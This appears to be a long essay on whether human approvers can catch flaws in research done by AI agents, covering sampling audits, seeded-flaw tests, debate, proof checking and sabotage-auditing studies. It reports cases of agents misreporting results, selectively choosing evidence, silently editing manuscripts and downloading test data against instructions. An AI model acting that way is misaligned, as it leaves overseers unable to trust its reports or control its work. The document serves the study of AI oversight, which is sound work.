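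Bowkis and colleagues give an example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. They identify three sources of such links. Agents may share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and a biased grader. Human reviewers may share blind spots. Studies may also use the same methods and concepts, whoever carries them out. All of these except shared weights and training also affect human research, but AI-run research adds more links between studies and many more papers to search for them.

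Some links between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others do not show up when someone compares papers two at a time. For example, when someone tosses two fair coins, any two of three facts (the first result, the second result and whether they match) are independent, but together they determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

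Safety engineers can partly remedy this by drawing a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, and calculating the risk from that. This would have corrected the example above, provided that someone knew the ten studies shared a test and could say how likely it was to be faulty. A digest that reported only "ten of ten studies passed" would have left out the fact that they shared a test.

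People can also disagree about what evidence means when they have seen it directly. METR had extensive access when it assessed Anthropic's research speed, but found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. An approver reading a digest would see less of the evidence and might see only one interpretation.

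### Asking an AI to pick the key papers

An AI could choose the few papers that matter most. A person could then read each one properly, and would find it easier to work out how three papers depend on each other than how 50 do. Bowkis and colleagues object that this only replaces the difficulty of combining the papers with a need to trust the AI's judgement about which ones are important.

That judgement is hard to supervise because it depends on the papers the approver doesn't read. Suppose five of the 50 papers contain unfavourable results. Three papers chosen at random would include none of the five 72% of the time. An AI could raise this to 100% by choosing the three with the strongest statistics or the widest agreement with other work, and either criterion would sound reasonable. The approver might read the three papers carefully, find them all sound, and know nothing about the other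 47.

The selection could go wrong without any bias towards approval. If the agents all accept the same mistaken theory, the agent choosing papers will probably consider those based on it the most important. It might dismiss an unusual paper that questions the shorter refusal test as marginal, even though the table above suggests that such a paper could be worth more than a hundred further passes.

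Bowkis and colleagues suggest a different way to shorten the evidence, which they call compactification. One agent would produce a few new pieces of research designed to contain the lessons of the whole collection. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the collection's conclusions, and better predictions would earn a higher score. This would make it harder to leave out an inconvenient result, because the second agent would then predict that result badly. But the score measures how well the new research reflects the old, so it would not reveal a mistake shared by the whole collection, and somebody would still have to test the shared assumptions.

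### What delegation needs to work

A defender of human approval can reply that nobody at the head of a large organisation reads everything. Directors delegate to managers, managers delegate to staff, and auditors check a sample. If this is good enough for banks and hospitals, it could be good enough for a laboratory with thousands of agents.

The reply is right that an approver does not need to read every report, but the benefit of reading a sample depends on what the laboratory does with the findings. Suppose again that six of the 30 daily reports are flawed. An approver who skims all 30 and catches 10% of the flawed ones stops 0.6 a day on average. An approver who picks two reports at random, spends three hours on each and catches 80% of any flaws stops only 0.32 a day, and the other 28 go through unread. Over a month of 20 working days, though, the thorough approver would find about six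 flawed reports among 40, which is strong evidence that something is wrong with the agents. The laboratory could respond by, for example, halting the work or re-examining past reports. If it only corrected the six reports and carried on, skimming would have caught more.

Samples are also much better for finding common flaws than rare ones. If just one of the month's 600 reports contained an error that could lead to a dangerous release, a random check of 40 would include it less than 7% of the time. Important decisions therefore need their own checks, even if the sample shows no problems.

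Delegation also depends on the people who receive the work. In a human organisation, the number of readers grows with the number of writers, and for almost every report, somebody who did the work can answer questions about it. With agents, output can grow tenfold while the number of people stays the same. A manager who wants to know why the refusal test changed may find that no person ever knew. The agents can explain the change, but the manager is then relying on another readout.

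Organisations can recover from poor delegation if they discover mistakes in time. A bank can discover bad loans when borrowers stop paying, and change its rules before it lends again. A laboratory can learn in the same way from reversible mistakes, such as a bad filter in a small training run. Delegating such decisions is therefore more reasonable than delegating a decision about release, where the laboratory may discover a mistake too late.

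Some laboratories already delegate in this way. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, described several stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third. At that stage, automatic checks review the work and people manage by exception, stepping in only when something signals a problem. This suits a person with 12 minutes per report, as long as the signals also cover problems the agents failed to notice or chose not to mention.

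## Checks on evidence the AI did not choose

The researcher with the two pages needed independent evidence, meaning evidence about the work that the AI being judged neither selected nor worded. A log entry picked at random would qualify, as would the output of a fixed program that runs on every experiment, but a second report from the same agents would not.

### Opening records at random

The simplest check is to pick some claims at random once the report is finished and trace each one back to the raw records. Suppose agents misreport a share *f* of their claims, and a person who checks a misreported claim recognises the problem with probability *q*. One check then finds a problem with probability *fq* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *fq*. If the checks are independent, the chance that *n* of them find at least one problem is

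1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ.

If agents misreport 5% of claims and the person recognises a misreported claim half the time, the person has a 40% chance of finding a problem with 20 checks and a 90% chance with 90 checks.

Bodkin and colleagues worked out how many checks this takes for auditors who recognise every failure. Halving the recognition rate roughly doubles the number.

| Share misreported | Problems the checker recognises | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
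|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 5% | Half | 28 | 91 | 182 |
| 10% | All | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 10% | Half | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 25% | All | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 25% | Half | 6 | 18 | 35 |

Coding agents differ widely in how often they misreport their work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers and compared each paper with the agent's files. The files contradicted 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. A person who recognised half of these mismatches would need to check 91 Codex papers to have a 90% chance of finding one, compared with 14 from Claude Code or five from Kimi Code. The agents ran on models from early 2026, so today's rates may be lower.

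How often a checker recognizes an error depends on what the checker looks for. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by nine research agents, found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A checker who only looked for the numbers in the agent's files would accept almost all of them, so the checker has to trace each number to the run it supposedly describes. But a failed trace is weak evidence of an error, because most claims that the study's automatic checker could not certify did have a source.

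AI auditors perform much better when they have access to the research records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from an AI research project and altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results. They scored an AI auditor using F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its accusations that were correct. Out of a perfect score of 1, the auditor scored 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the report. If at least half of its accusations were correct, the lower score means it found fewer than one in five of the altered claims.

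The same team gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found one error between them, an average of 0.25 each. The four who also had the research record and an AI audit agent found an average of 3.5 each. The gap is large for such small groups, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from the records and how much from the agent.

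Poorly organised records can still hide an omission. In another system's files, Queen and colleagues removed the report's warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to judge it. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

A check that starts from the report's claims also cannot find results left out of the report. The person should therefore draw some of the sample from the list of runs. In the invented project, four of the 40 runs weakened refusals. Ten runs drawn at random would include at least one of those four 70% of the time, if the computing system kept the list and the agents could not edit it.

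Some checks can run on every result, so sampling is unnecessary. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the analysis. Before each experiment, the researchers registered the plan and stored a digital fingerprint of it so that later changes would be detectable. A program then compared every reported number with the logs. The project's checks caught a statistic that wrongly included some decisions, and also caught an agent shortening the manuscript without saying so.

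### Writing down a view before reading the agent's

An approver can also record an opinion before the agent gives one. This offers limited protection, since in the farm trial 60% of the analysts who had stated a preference switched when the agent argued against it. But the record lets a laboratory count how often its approvers change their minds and in which direction.

For research reports, it may help more to write down what the report should contain before reading it. The researcher could have listed refusal results for every promising filter and confirmation that the test had not changed, and could then have seen that the two pages included neither. This only works for gaps the researcher can anticipate.

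Requiring human approval does not make people check evidence the AI did not choose. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had built for reviewing scientific literature with compulsory human checkpoints. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of the 63 participants rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. These are stated attitudes, so they don't show how many would have skipped a check. Islam and colleagues also cite research by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that force people to think before accepting an AI's answer. People relied less on wrong advice with these interfaces but liked them less, so a laboratory that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction might pick one that leaves people more reliant on wrong advice.

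Reviewers can also ask for the best case on both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments about unfamiliar technologies with 507 people. In the main comparison, participants chose which of two statements was true and recorded their confidence. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which was false half the time, before choosing again.

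Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group given the debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the group given a single adviser. Both groups had committed to an answer first, so committing first was not enough to make one-sided advice useful. The debate group started lower, though, finished only about nine points ahead, and was still wrong 42% of the time.

One-sided advice may become more harmful as AI improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with human judges, in which many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

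If one agent writes the cases for and against its own proposal, it can choose a weak objection. The case against the larger training run would have been strong only if its author had read about the four filters in the logs and had a reason to mention them.

### Questioning the people who approved the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to gather evidence about the approvers. An independent auditor selects a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them at short notice to a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. These people may use an AI to find and display documents, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.

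Together, the team's members must show a deep understanding of the design, the code and the research process. They need only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results, and nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. A failure pauses the release of any system that depends on the work until someone closes the gap. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, and individuals face no penalty for a bad result.

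In the invented project, the auditor could have seen the Wednesday change in the logs and asked the researcher why the agents replaced the refusal test. The researcher would not have known about the replacement, and the auditor would have learned that the approval rested on the two pages.

However, the audit tests people's understanding, and people can understand a flawed experiment and still believe in it. The researcher might have known about the shorter test and wrongly considered it adequate. An auditor who made the same mistake would pass the work. A failed audit also doesn't mean the research is wrong.

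Nobody has yet tried these audits in a frontier laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature and that few organisations could supply auditors with enough technical knowledge. Most of those organisations also depend on laboratories' voluntary cooperation, which could make them reluctant to fail anyone. Short notice should limit cramming, but people could still prepare by asking an AI to explain the work each week. That would be better than not understanding the work, but their knowledge would still come from an AI's account of it.

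### Three decisions reserved for a person

A laboratory can also design its workflow so that agents cannot continue without a human decision. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this on 200 AI-run social science studies. The studies used four datasets, including UK Biobank and population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

In half of the studies, agents went from question to manuscript without stopping and wrote their own code to prepare and analyse the data. In the other half, fixed programs did this work and a person made three decisions: which question to study, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether to publish. The person made the first two before seeing the final estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reasoning in both halves. Three experts found at least one critical failure in 72% of the unconstrained studies and 16%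 of the constrained ones.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the people from that of the fixed programs, because the constrained studies had both. Another 80 runs on two of the datasets varied them separately.

| Failure rate | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code handles the data | 45% | 70% |

Using both human decisions and fixed programs cut failures by 50 percentage points compared with using neither. Adding human decisions cut failures by 15 points when the fixed programs were already in place and by 25 when they were not. The average is 20 points, or two fifths of the total reduction. If the same split held in the main experiment, human decisions would account for about 22 points of its 56-point reduction. Each combination of safeguards was tested in only 20 runs, so the 20-point average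 has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and human decisions could account for anything from almost none to most of the reduction.

The scoring also favours the human decisions. Zhu and colleagues counted a study as a success if the person refused to publish it because of a flaw. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad claims out of print, but a person who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. In the constrained half, 35% of studies lacked a credible causal method, yet only 16% counted as failures. Studies that the person stopped probably account for most of the difference. The failure rate doesn't show how many sound studies the person also stopped, so it can't measure how well the person distinguished flawed studies from sound ones.

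One case shows why the combination might work. An agent tried to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban people. A test run by a fixed program showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. The AI reviewers at first played this down and suggested repairs. The person refused to publish because of this test result, which no agent had chosen to run or report.

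An approver with 30 studies a day would still have to make 90 decisions if each study required three. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a system for economic theory that uses human judgement for the decisions that are hardest to reverse, because researchers' attention is scarce.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics offers the strongest check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, whether a human or an AI wrote the proof. Ding and colleagues call this the purest case of research with a built-in verifier. An approver can ignore the AI's summary and does not have to follow the proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

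On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. A few experts could not referee that many manuscripts by hand in a month.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a sign error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the release, but that figure includes only errors found within a day.

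Lean rejects a proof step with a mistaken sign, because the step no longer follows. Human referees of a formal proof can therefore leave the steps to Lean and spend their time checking whether the theorem is the one people wanted, which Lean can't determine.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) explains that a passing check certifies only the formal statement, and that no general procedure can decide whether that statement matches what the author meant. In a small trial of tools for checking such claims, one claim had two readings, and the tools refuted one and proved the other. An agent that reported only "the claim is proved" would have misled anyone who had the refuted reading in mind.

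A formal statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. Suppose an AI proves that every filter in a certain class preserves refusals, but its definition of the class contains a contradiction, so no filter belongs to it. Lean would accept the theorem, but the laboratory would learn nothing about any real filter. Somebody has to read the definitions and the statement, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. It still takes expertise, and the approver can't safely leave it to the AI that wrote them.

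Most AI research makes claims that mathematics alone can't settle. A proof could show that a program calculates the refusal rate correctly, but not that the shorter test contains the right dangerous requests. Which requests are right depends on how people will use the model and how the model will respond.

### Two AIs and a judge

Where no proof is possible, an approver can ask other AI systems to look for flaws. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one way to do this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person judges which made the better case. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge may need to check only the final point of disagreement. In the invented project, an opposing AI could have pointed to the log entry where the refusal test changed. The researcher could have checked that entry in a minute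 without reading the other logs.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the main theoretical result: with optimal play, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could use debate to answer any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. In practice, debaters don't play optimally and judges make mistakes.

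*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with AI judges on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 F1 points in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

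In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also did less checking of its own after receiving the criticism, which it accepted on the critic's word. In the successful pairings, the first critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. An approver might therefore get most of the value from a single independent critique, if the critic is good at finding errors and somebody verifies what it finds.

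Weaker AI models may be poor substitutes for the human judge. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although this could be due to chance. In most settings, the AI judges didn't improve nearly as much as people did. The AI judges started with much higher accuracy, which left less room to improve, but a laboratory still can't assume that a method that helps human judges will work when AI replaces them.

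### Reviewers with and without the files

Zhang and colleagues showed that a polished paper can fool an AI reviewer. They tested the automated reviewer behind PaperReview.ai, which also supplied the scores for the FARS dashboard, on 200 human-written papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted or rejected. It favoured accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. If the conference's decisions were all correct, the reviewer's discrimination (the difference between those two rates) was only 0.24.

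An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission. Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review all 117 agent-written papers with access to the code and logs. Average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, and almost every paper dropped below the acceptance threshold. Both kinds of AI review were still too generous. For example, they gave credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength.

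The workflow files also made the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested much more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that, across all the flaws in a balanced set of cases, the auditor's accuracy was 53.7% with the manuscript alone, barely better than chance, and 81.5% with the files. If half of the projects were flawed, these figures correspond to a discrimination of 0.07 and 0.63.

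Using several different reviewers helps too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93, because they missed different errors. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged every paragraph could have scored well. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An AI-written report that leaves out unfavourable results has the same kind of flaw, which a pool of reviewers who read only the report is least likely to notice.

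Different systems can also share blind spots, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. The extreme case is copies of one model, such as the two debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Each of Zhang and colleagues' three agents reviewed its own papers as well as the others'.

Using an AI to check the evidence also recreates the original problem. The approver who can't read 40 experiments asks an AI to audit them, and the AI then chooses what goes in the audit report. It may have found five problems and mentioned only the two it considered serious, or found none because it opened only the tidy files. *pAI-Econ-claude* warns that a checking agent that certifies correctness takes over the risk of confident error and hides it behind apparent verification.

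Adding another auditor to check the audit would only move the problem again. The audit report is more useful if it lists every file the auditor opened and gives an exact location in the records for each finding, so that a person can check some of the findings. In Queen and colleagues' study, one participant challenged the audit agent's claim of a numerical error by pointing to a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim. The records can also show problems that nobody planted. An audit agent traced some of a research system's results to test data that the system had downloaded against instructions. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and repeated the work.

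### Judging the process or the record

Some writers argue that people don't need to judge each result. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. If people understand how an AI works and what it is trying to do, they may have reason to trust research they can't fully assess. Joshua Clymer goes further in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (February 2025), arguing that developers should aim to hand safety research over to AI agents once they have good evidence that the agents are at least as trustworthy and capable as the people they replace.

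This is how people usually deal with experts, and it could save a great deal of work. A laboratory could accept routine results with less scrutiny if it had people choose the tests, recorded every run automatically and hid final scores from the agents while they selected a method. The large differences between Zhang and colleagues' three agents also suggest that knowing which system did the work is useful. A reader who knew only that Codex had written a paper would have good reason to expect the paper's numbers to match the files.

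An agent can report weak research faithfully, so a good record on reporting may be little evidence of research quality. The same Codex papers often relied on experiments that were too small, and Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of them underpowered.

Records also take a long time to build. If an agent completes *n* randomly chosen tasks without a failure, people can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 tasks without a failure would show, with that confidence, that it fails less than about 1% of the time, if the checker never missed a failure. A checker who caught only half of the failures would need about 600 tasks. At one thorough check per working day, 300 checks would take over a year, and the laboratory may have replaced the agent by then. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for small training runs that people can repeat, but far too high for a decision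 to release a dangerous model.

The most serious objection is that a good record on work people could check is weak evidence about work they can't, which also weakened the comparison with hiring. Developers can partly test for a difference between the two by giving agents problems that look impossible to check but whose answers a few people know. However, an agent that recognised these as tests could still pass them all. Evidence from inside the model might help rule that out, but probes did no better than chance on the misleading models Wen and colleagues trained.

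Clymer's standard also compares the agents with the people they would replace, so a laboratory would need to know how many flaws its human researchers and approvers miss. Without that figure, it could not tell whether an agent with a 1% failure rate was an improvement on the human process or much worse.

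## How to measure whether approval catches anything

A laboratory's ordinary records don't show how many flaws its approvers miss. Suppose approvers in three laboratories each judge 100 proposals and approve 98.

| Laboratory | Flawed proposals | Flawed ones refused | Sound ones refused | Flawed share of approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent agents, careful approver | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
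| Poor agents, weak approver | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18% |
| Poor agents, approver who refuses at random | 20 | 0.4 on average | 1.6 on average | 20% |

Even the laboratories could not tell from the 98% approval rate which row was theirs, because they don't know how many proposals were flawed.

Time spent on review is a poor measure of whether approval catches flaws, because extra effort doesn't help if the readout shows no sign of the flaw. Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure too. In the farm trial, analysts who had always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

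A record without known failures can also be misleading. If the weak approver lets 18 flawed proposals through, and each flaw has a 2% chance of being discovered within a year, the chance that none is discovered in that year is 0.98¹⁸, or 70%. In alignment research, the first sign of such a flaw might be a deployed model doing serious harm.

### Planting the flaws

In a seeded-flaw test, a laboratory plants errors in some pieces of research, mixes them with sound ones and asks reviewers to judge them all without knowing which are which. Because the laboratory knows the answers, it can calculate both the catch rate and the pass rate. A test for approvers of AI research could work like this:

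1. Independent experts thoroughly check a set of finished projects.
2. The laboratory picks half of them at random and plants a flaw in the work itself, such as a weaker refusal test.
3. The usual agent writes a readout of each project from its records, without knowing about the test.
4. Approvers judge the readouts with their usual time and tools, and give reasons for each decision.

Planting a flaw in the records before the agent writes its report tests both whether the agent discloses the flaw and whether approvers catch it. An error added to a finished report would mostly test proofreading. Approvers' reasons for their decisions show whether they found the flaw or refused the project for something else. If experienced researchers miss simple planted flaws, they will probably miss subtle ones too, even when no AI is trying to hide anything.

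Other industries already test their reviewers with planted cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the test organisers know but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they know of no comparable published test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors.

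### Twenty-five auditors and 22 research records

The closest test so far used human-led research as a stand-in for the work of a future AI. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one expert carried out ten new safety projects honestly, then repeated nine of them, three of those twice, secretly steering each repeat towards a wrong conclusion. This produced ten honest records and twelve sabotaged ones.

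Twenty-five auditors with varying experience carried out 104 audits. They could read the final report, the code and a log of the work, and they could rerun experiments and consult AI systems. They also received AI-written audits of each record. They had 90 minutes of working time per record and knew that about half of the records were sabotaged.

If a suspicion of at least 50% counts as a refusal, auditors refused the research in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones. This gives a catch rate of 55%, a pass rate of 65% and a discrimination of 0.2. When Shenoy and colleagues compared random pairs of audits, the auditor of the sabotaged record was more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error on the 59% ran from 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than chance.

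Many auditors who correctly suspected sabotage had not found the actual flaw. The sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws, and auditors could make five guesses about what was wrong. They fully identified a flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have, and partly identified it in another 9%. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor's guess was even partly right.

More time helped little, raising the share of full identifications from 14% at 30 minutes to 17% at 90 minutes. Auditors also dropped or made vaguer nine of the 22 correct diagnoses they had made in the first half hour, although inconsistent grading may explain some of this. Their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate than always answering 50%, with an average squared error of 0.264 against 0.250.

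AI auditors probably did better than human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra 26%, although neither could run experiments. Together, the human and AI audits still failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws.

These results don't give a catch rate for approvers in a laboratory. One person produced all the sabotage and knew the honest result before starting. The auditors also had to distinguish sabotage from honest mistakes, whereas an approver only needs to notice that something is wrong. Some of the 17 false alarms may have been reasonable reactions to real weaknesses in honest work. But unlike an approver with 12 minutes and a two-page report, the auditors had the full record, an hour and a half, and a strong reason to be suspicious.

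### How many planted flaws are enough

If approvers have a catch rate of *c*, they will catch all of *n* independent planted flaws with probability *c*ⁿ. Suppose they catch 20 out of 20. If their true catch rate were 86%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰), and less often if the rate were lower. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least 86%.

| Planted flaws caught | Catch rate is at least (95% confidence) |
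|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 72% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

How high the catch rate must be depends on the decision. Suppose again that a fifth of candidate models are dangerous, that releasing a dangerous one does a hundred times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, and that the approver passes 95% of the safe ones. Out of every 100 candidates, the approver releases 76 safe models, and the harm outweighs their benefit if the approver also releases more than 0.76 of the 20 dangerous ones on average. The catch rate must therefore be above 96%. To be 95% confident that it is, the laboratory would have to plant at least 78 flaws and the approver would have to catch them all.

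Showing that approval works poorly takes much less evidence. If approvers caught only four of 20 flaws, the laboratory could be 95% confident that their catch rate was below about 40%, and it would have good reason to change the process before testing further.

The test must also include sound projects, because an approver who refused everything would catch all 20 flawed ones. The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent. Twenty versions of the same coding error would show whether approvers recognise that error, but little about whether they would notice a missing experiment.

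### Swapping the readout

A readout-swap test would measure how much the agent's report determines what approvers decide, whereas a seeded-flaw test measures how often they are right. The laboratory would randomly divide approvers into three groups and have them judge the same finished projects. One group would read the agent's report, another the raw record, and the third a report written to favour the opposite conclusion. Both reports would be the same length and contain only true statements.

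For the invented project, the opposing report could open with the four filters that weakened refusals and the change of test. For a sound project, it might dwell on crashed runs and small samples. These results are hypothetical:

| What approvers read | Sound projects approved | Flawed projects approved | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 94% | 86% | 0.08 |
| The raw record | 80% | 35% | 0.45 |
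| The opposing report | 20% | 12% | 0.08 |

Here, swapping one report for the other changes the approval rate by 74 percentage points, while the difference between sound and flawed work changes it by only eight, so whoever writes the report in effect makes the decision. The group with the raw record does much better, which shows that these approvers can recognise flaws when they can see them. The laboratory should therefore improve its readouts before it looks for better approvers. If the raw record didn't help either, the approvers would need more time, more expertise or better tools.

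The farm trial similarly randomised an agent's preference, but this test would use finished reports and add projects whose quality is known. A laboratory would need about 60 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 90% to 70%, but each approver could judge several projects, so the test doesn't need many people. Nobody in the raw-record group could read the logs of 40 experiments in 12 minutes. The laboratory could give some members of that group the usual time and others a full day, to separate what approvers can learn in practice from what the record contains.

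Luo and colleagues did part of this when they compared an AI auditor's verdicts with and without access to the logs and code. They did not include an opposing report, so their experiment shows how much information the paper lacked but not how much a report can influence its reader's verdict.

### Research with known answers

Planted flaws are artificial, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that an agent could not have seen in training. In one version, agents receive a real project's early notes, meeting records and code, and continue the work. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest comparing the agents with human researchers. A laboratory could also ask approvers who don't know the published result to judge the agents' work. Any errors in that work would be ones the agents made on their own.

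Approvers would struggle to do well by guessing the results. When researchers predicted the outcomes of six of the honest projects in Shenoy and colleagues' study, only 40% of their answers were fully correct. But a flawed study can still reach the right conclusion, as the agent that measured one fruit fly nearly did, so somebody must check the method as well as the answer.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't. For example, a software engineer could decide whether to approve an agent's statistical analysis, and a statistician could then judge whether the decision was right. The engineer would stand in for a future approver whose agents know more than any human expert. Researchers could test which tools or forms of review bring the engineer's decisions closer to the statistician's.

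Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to test an overall safety assessment. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a whole collection of papers, and a second team, with help from agents, would try to find them. The organisers would list which errors escaped, how serious they were and which review methods worked best. Testing single reports could not show whether approvers notice that ten favourable studies all depend on the same faulty test.

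All these methods need an answer key, and experts don't always agree on one. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, with the better proposal in each pair labeled. It estimates that experienced safety researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. An approver who disagreed with almost a quarter of the labels could therefore be as good as a typical expert. Planted flaws should be clear mistakes, but then the test covers hard-to-supervise tasks poorly.

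### Why a good score can flatter

A reviewer can get almost any score depending on which flaws the test uses. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted bugs in one set of programs every time. A second set contained code that was wrong only because it broke the conventions of a field such as insurance or aircraft maintenance, and the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed even most of the blatant ones.

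Planted errors may be easier to find than errors that survive training, which tend to be ones people overlook. Litvak warns that nobody knows how the errors planted in the psychology papers compare with those in real ones. The difference in difficulty would be larger if an AI chose when to cheat. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, no human or AI auditor identified any flaws in the attacks that the saboteur had expected to be hardest to catch.

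A laboratory can partly correct for this by studying real flaws. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how closely people reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, then comparing defect rates and how long the defects took to surface. This method includes only flaws that somebody eventually finds.

Two review teams working independently can give a rough estimate of how many flaws neither has found. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a set of reports, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain unfound. If the teams tend to miss the same flaws, the true number is higher.

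Approvers may also be more careful when they expect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think seeded-flaw tests probably overstate detection. To limit this effect, a laboratory could hide a few planted flaws among ordinary work, but results would take longer. If one report in 50 contained a planted flaw, an approver who reviewed 30 reports a day would need about 98 working days to see 59 planted flaws. Pooling results from ten approvers would shorten this to about ten days but would give only their average detection rate. Somebody would also have to know where the planted flaws were and catch any that approvers missed before other work relied on them.

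By the end of those 98 days, the laboratory might be using a new model. Its mistakes could be less familiar and its reports more persuasive, so a catch rate measured on the old model's work would no longer apply. Each new model therefore needs its own test. The laboratory can give it some of the same altered records to write up and check whether it discloses the flaws more or less openly than the old model did.

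### What a laboratory could publish

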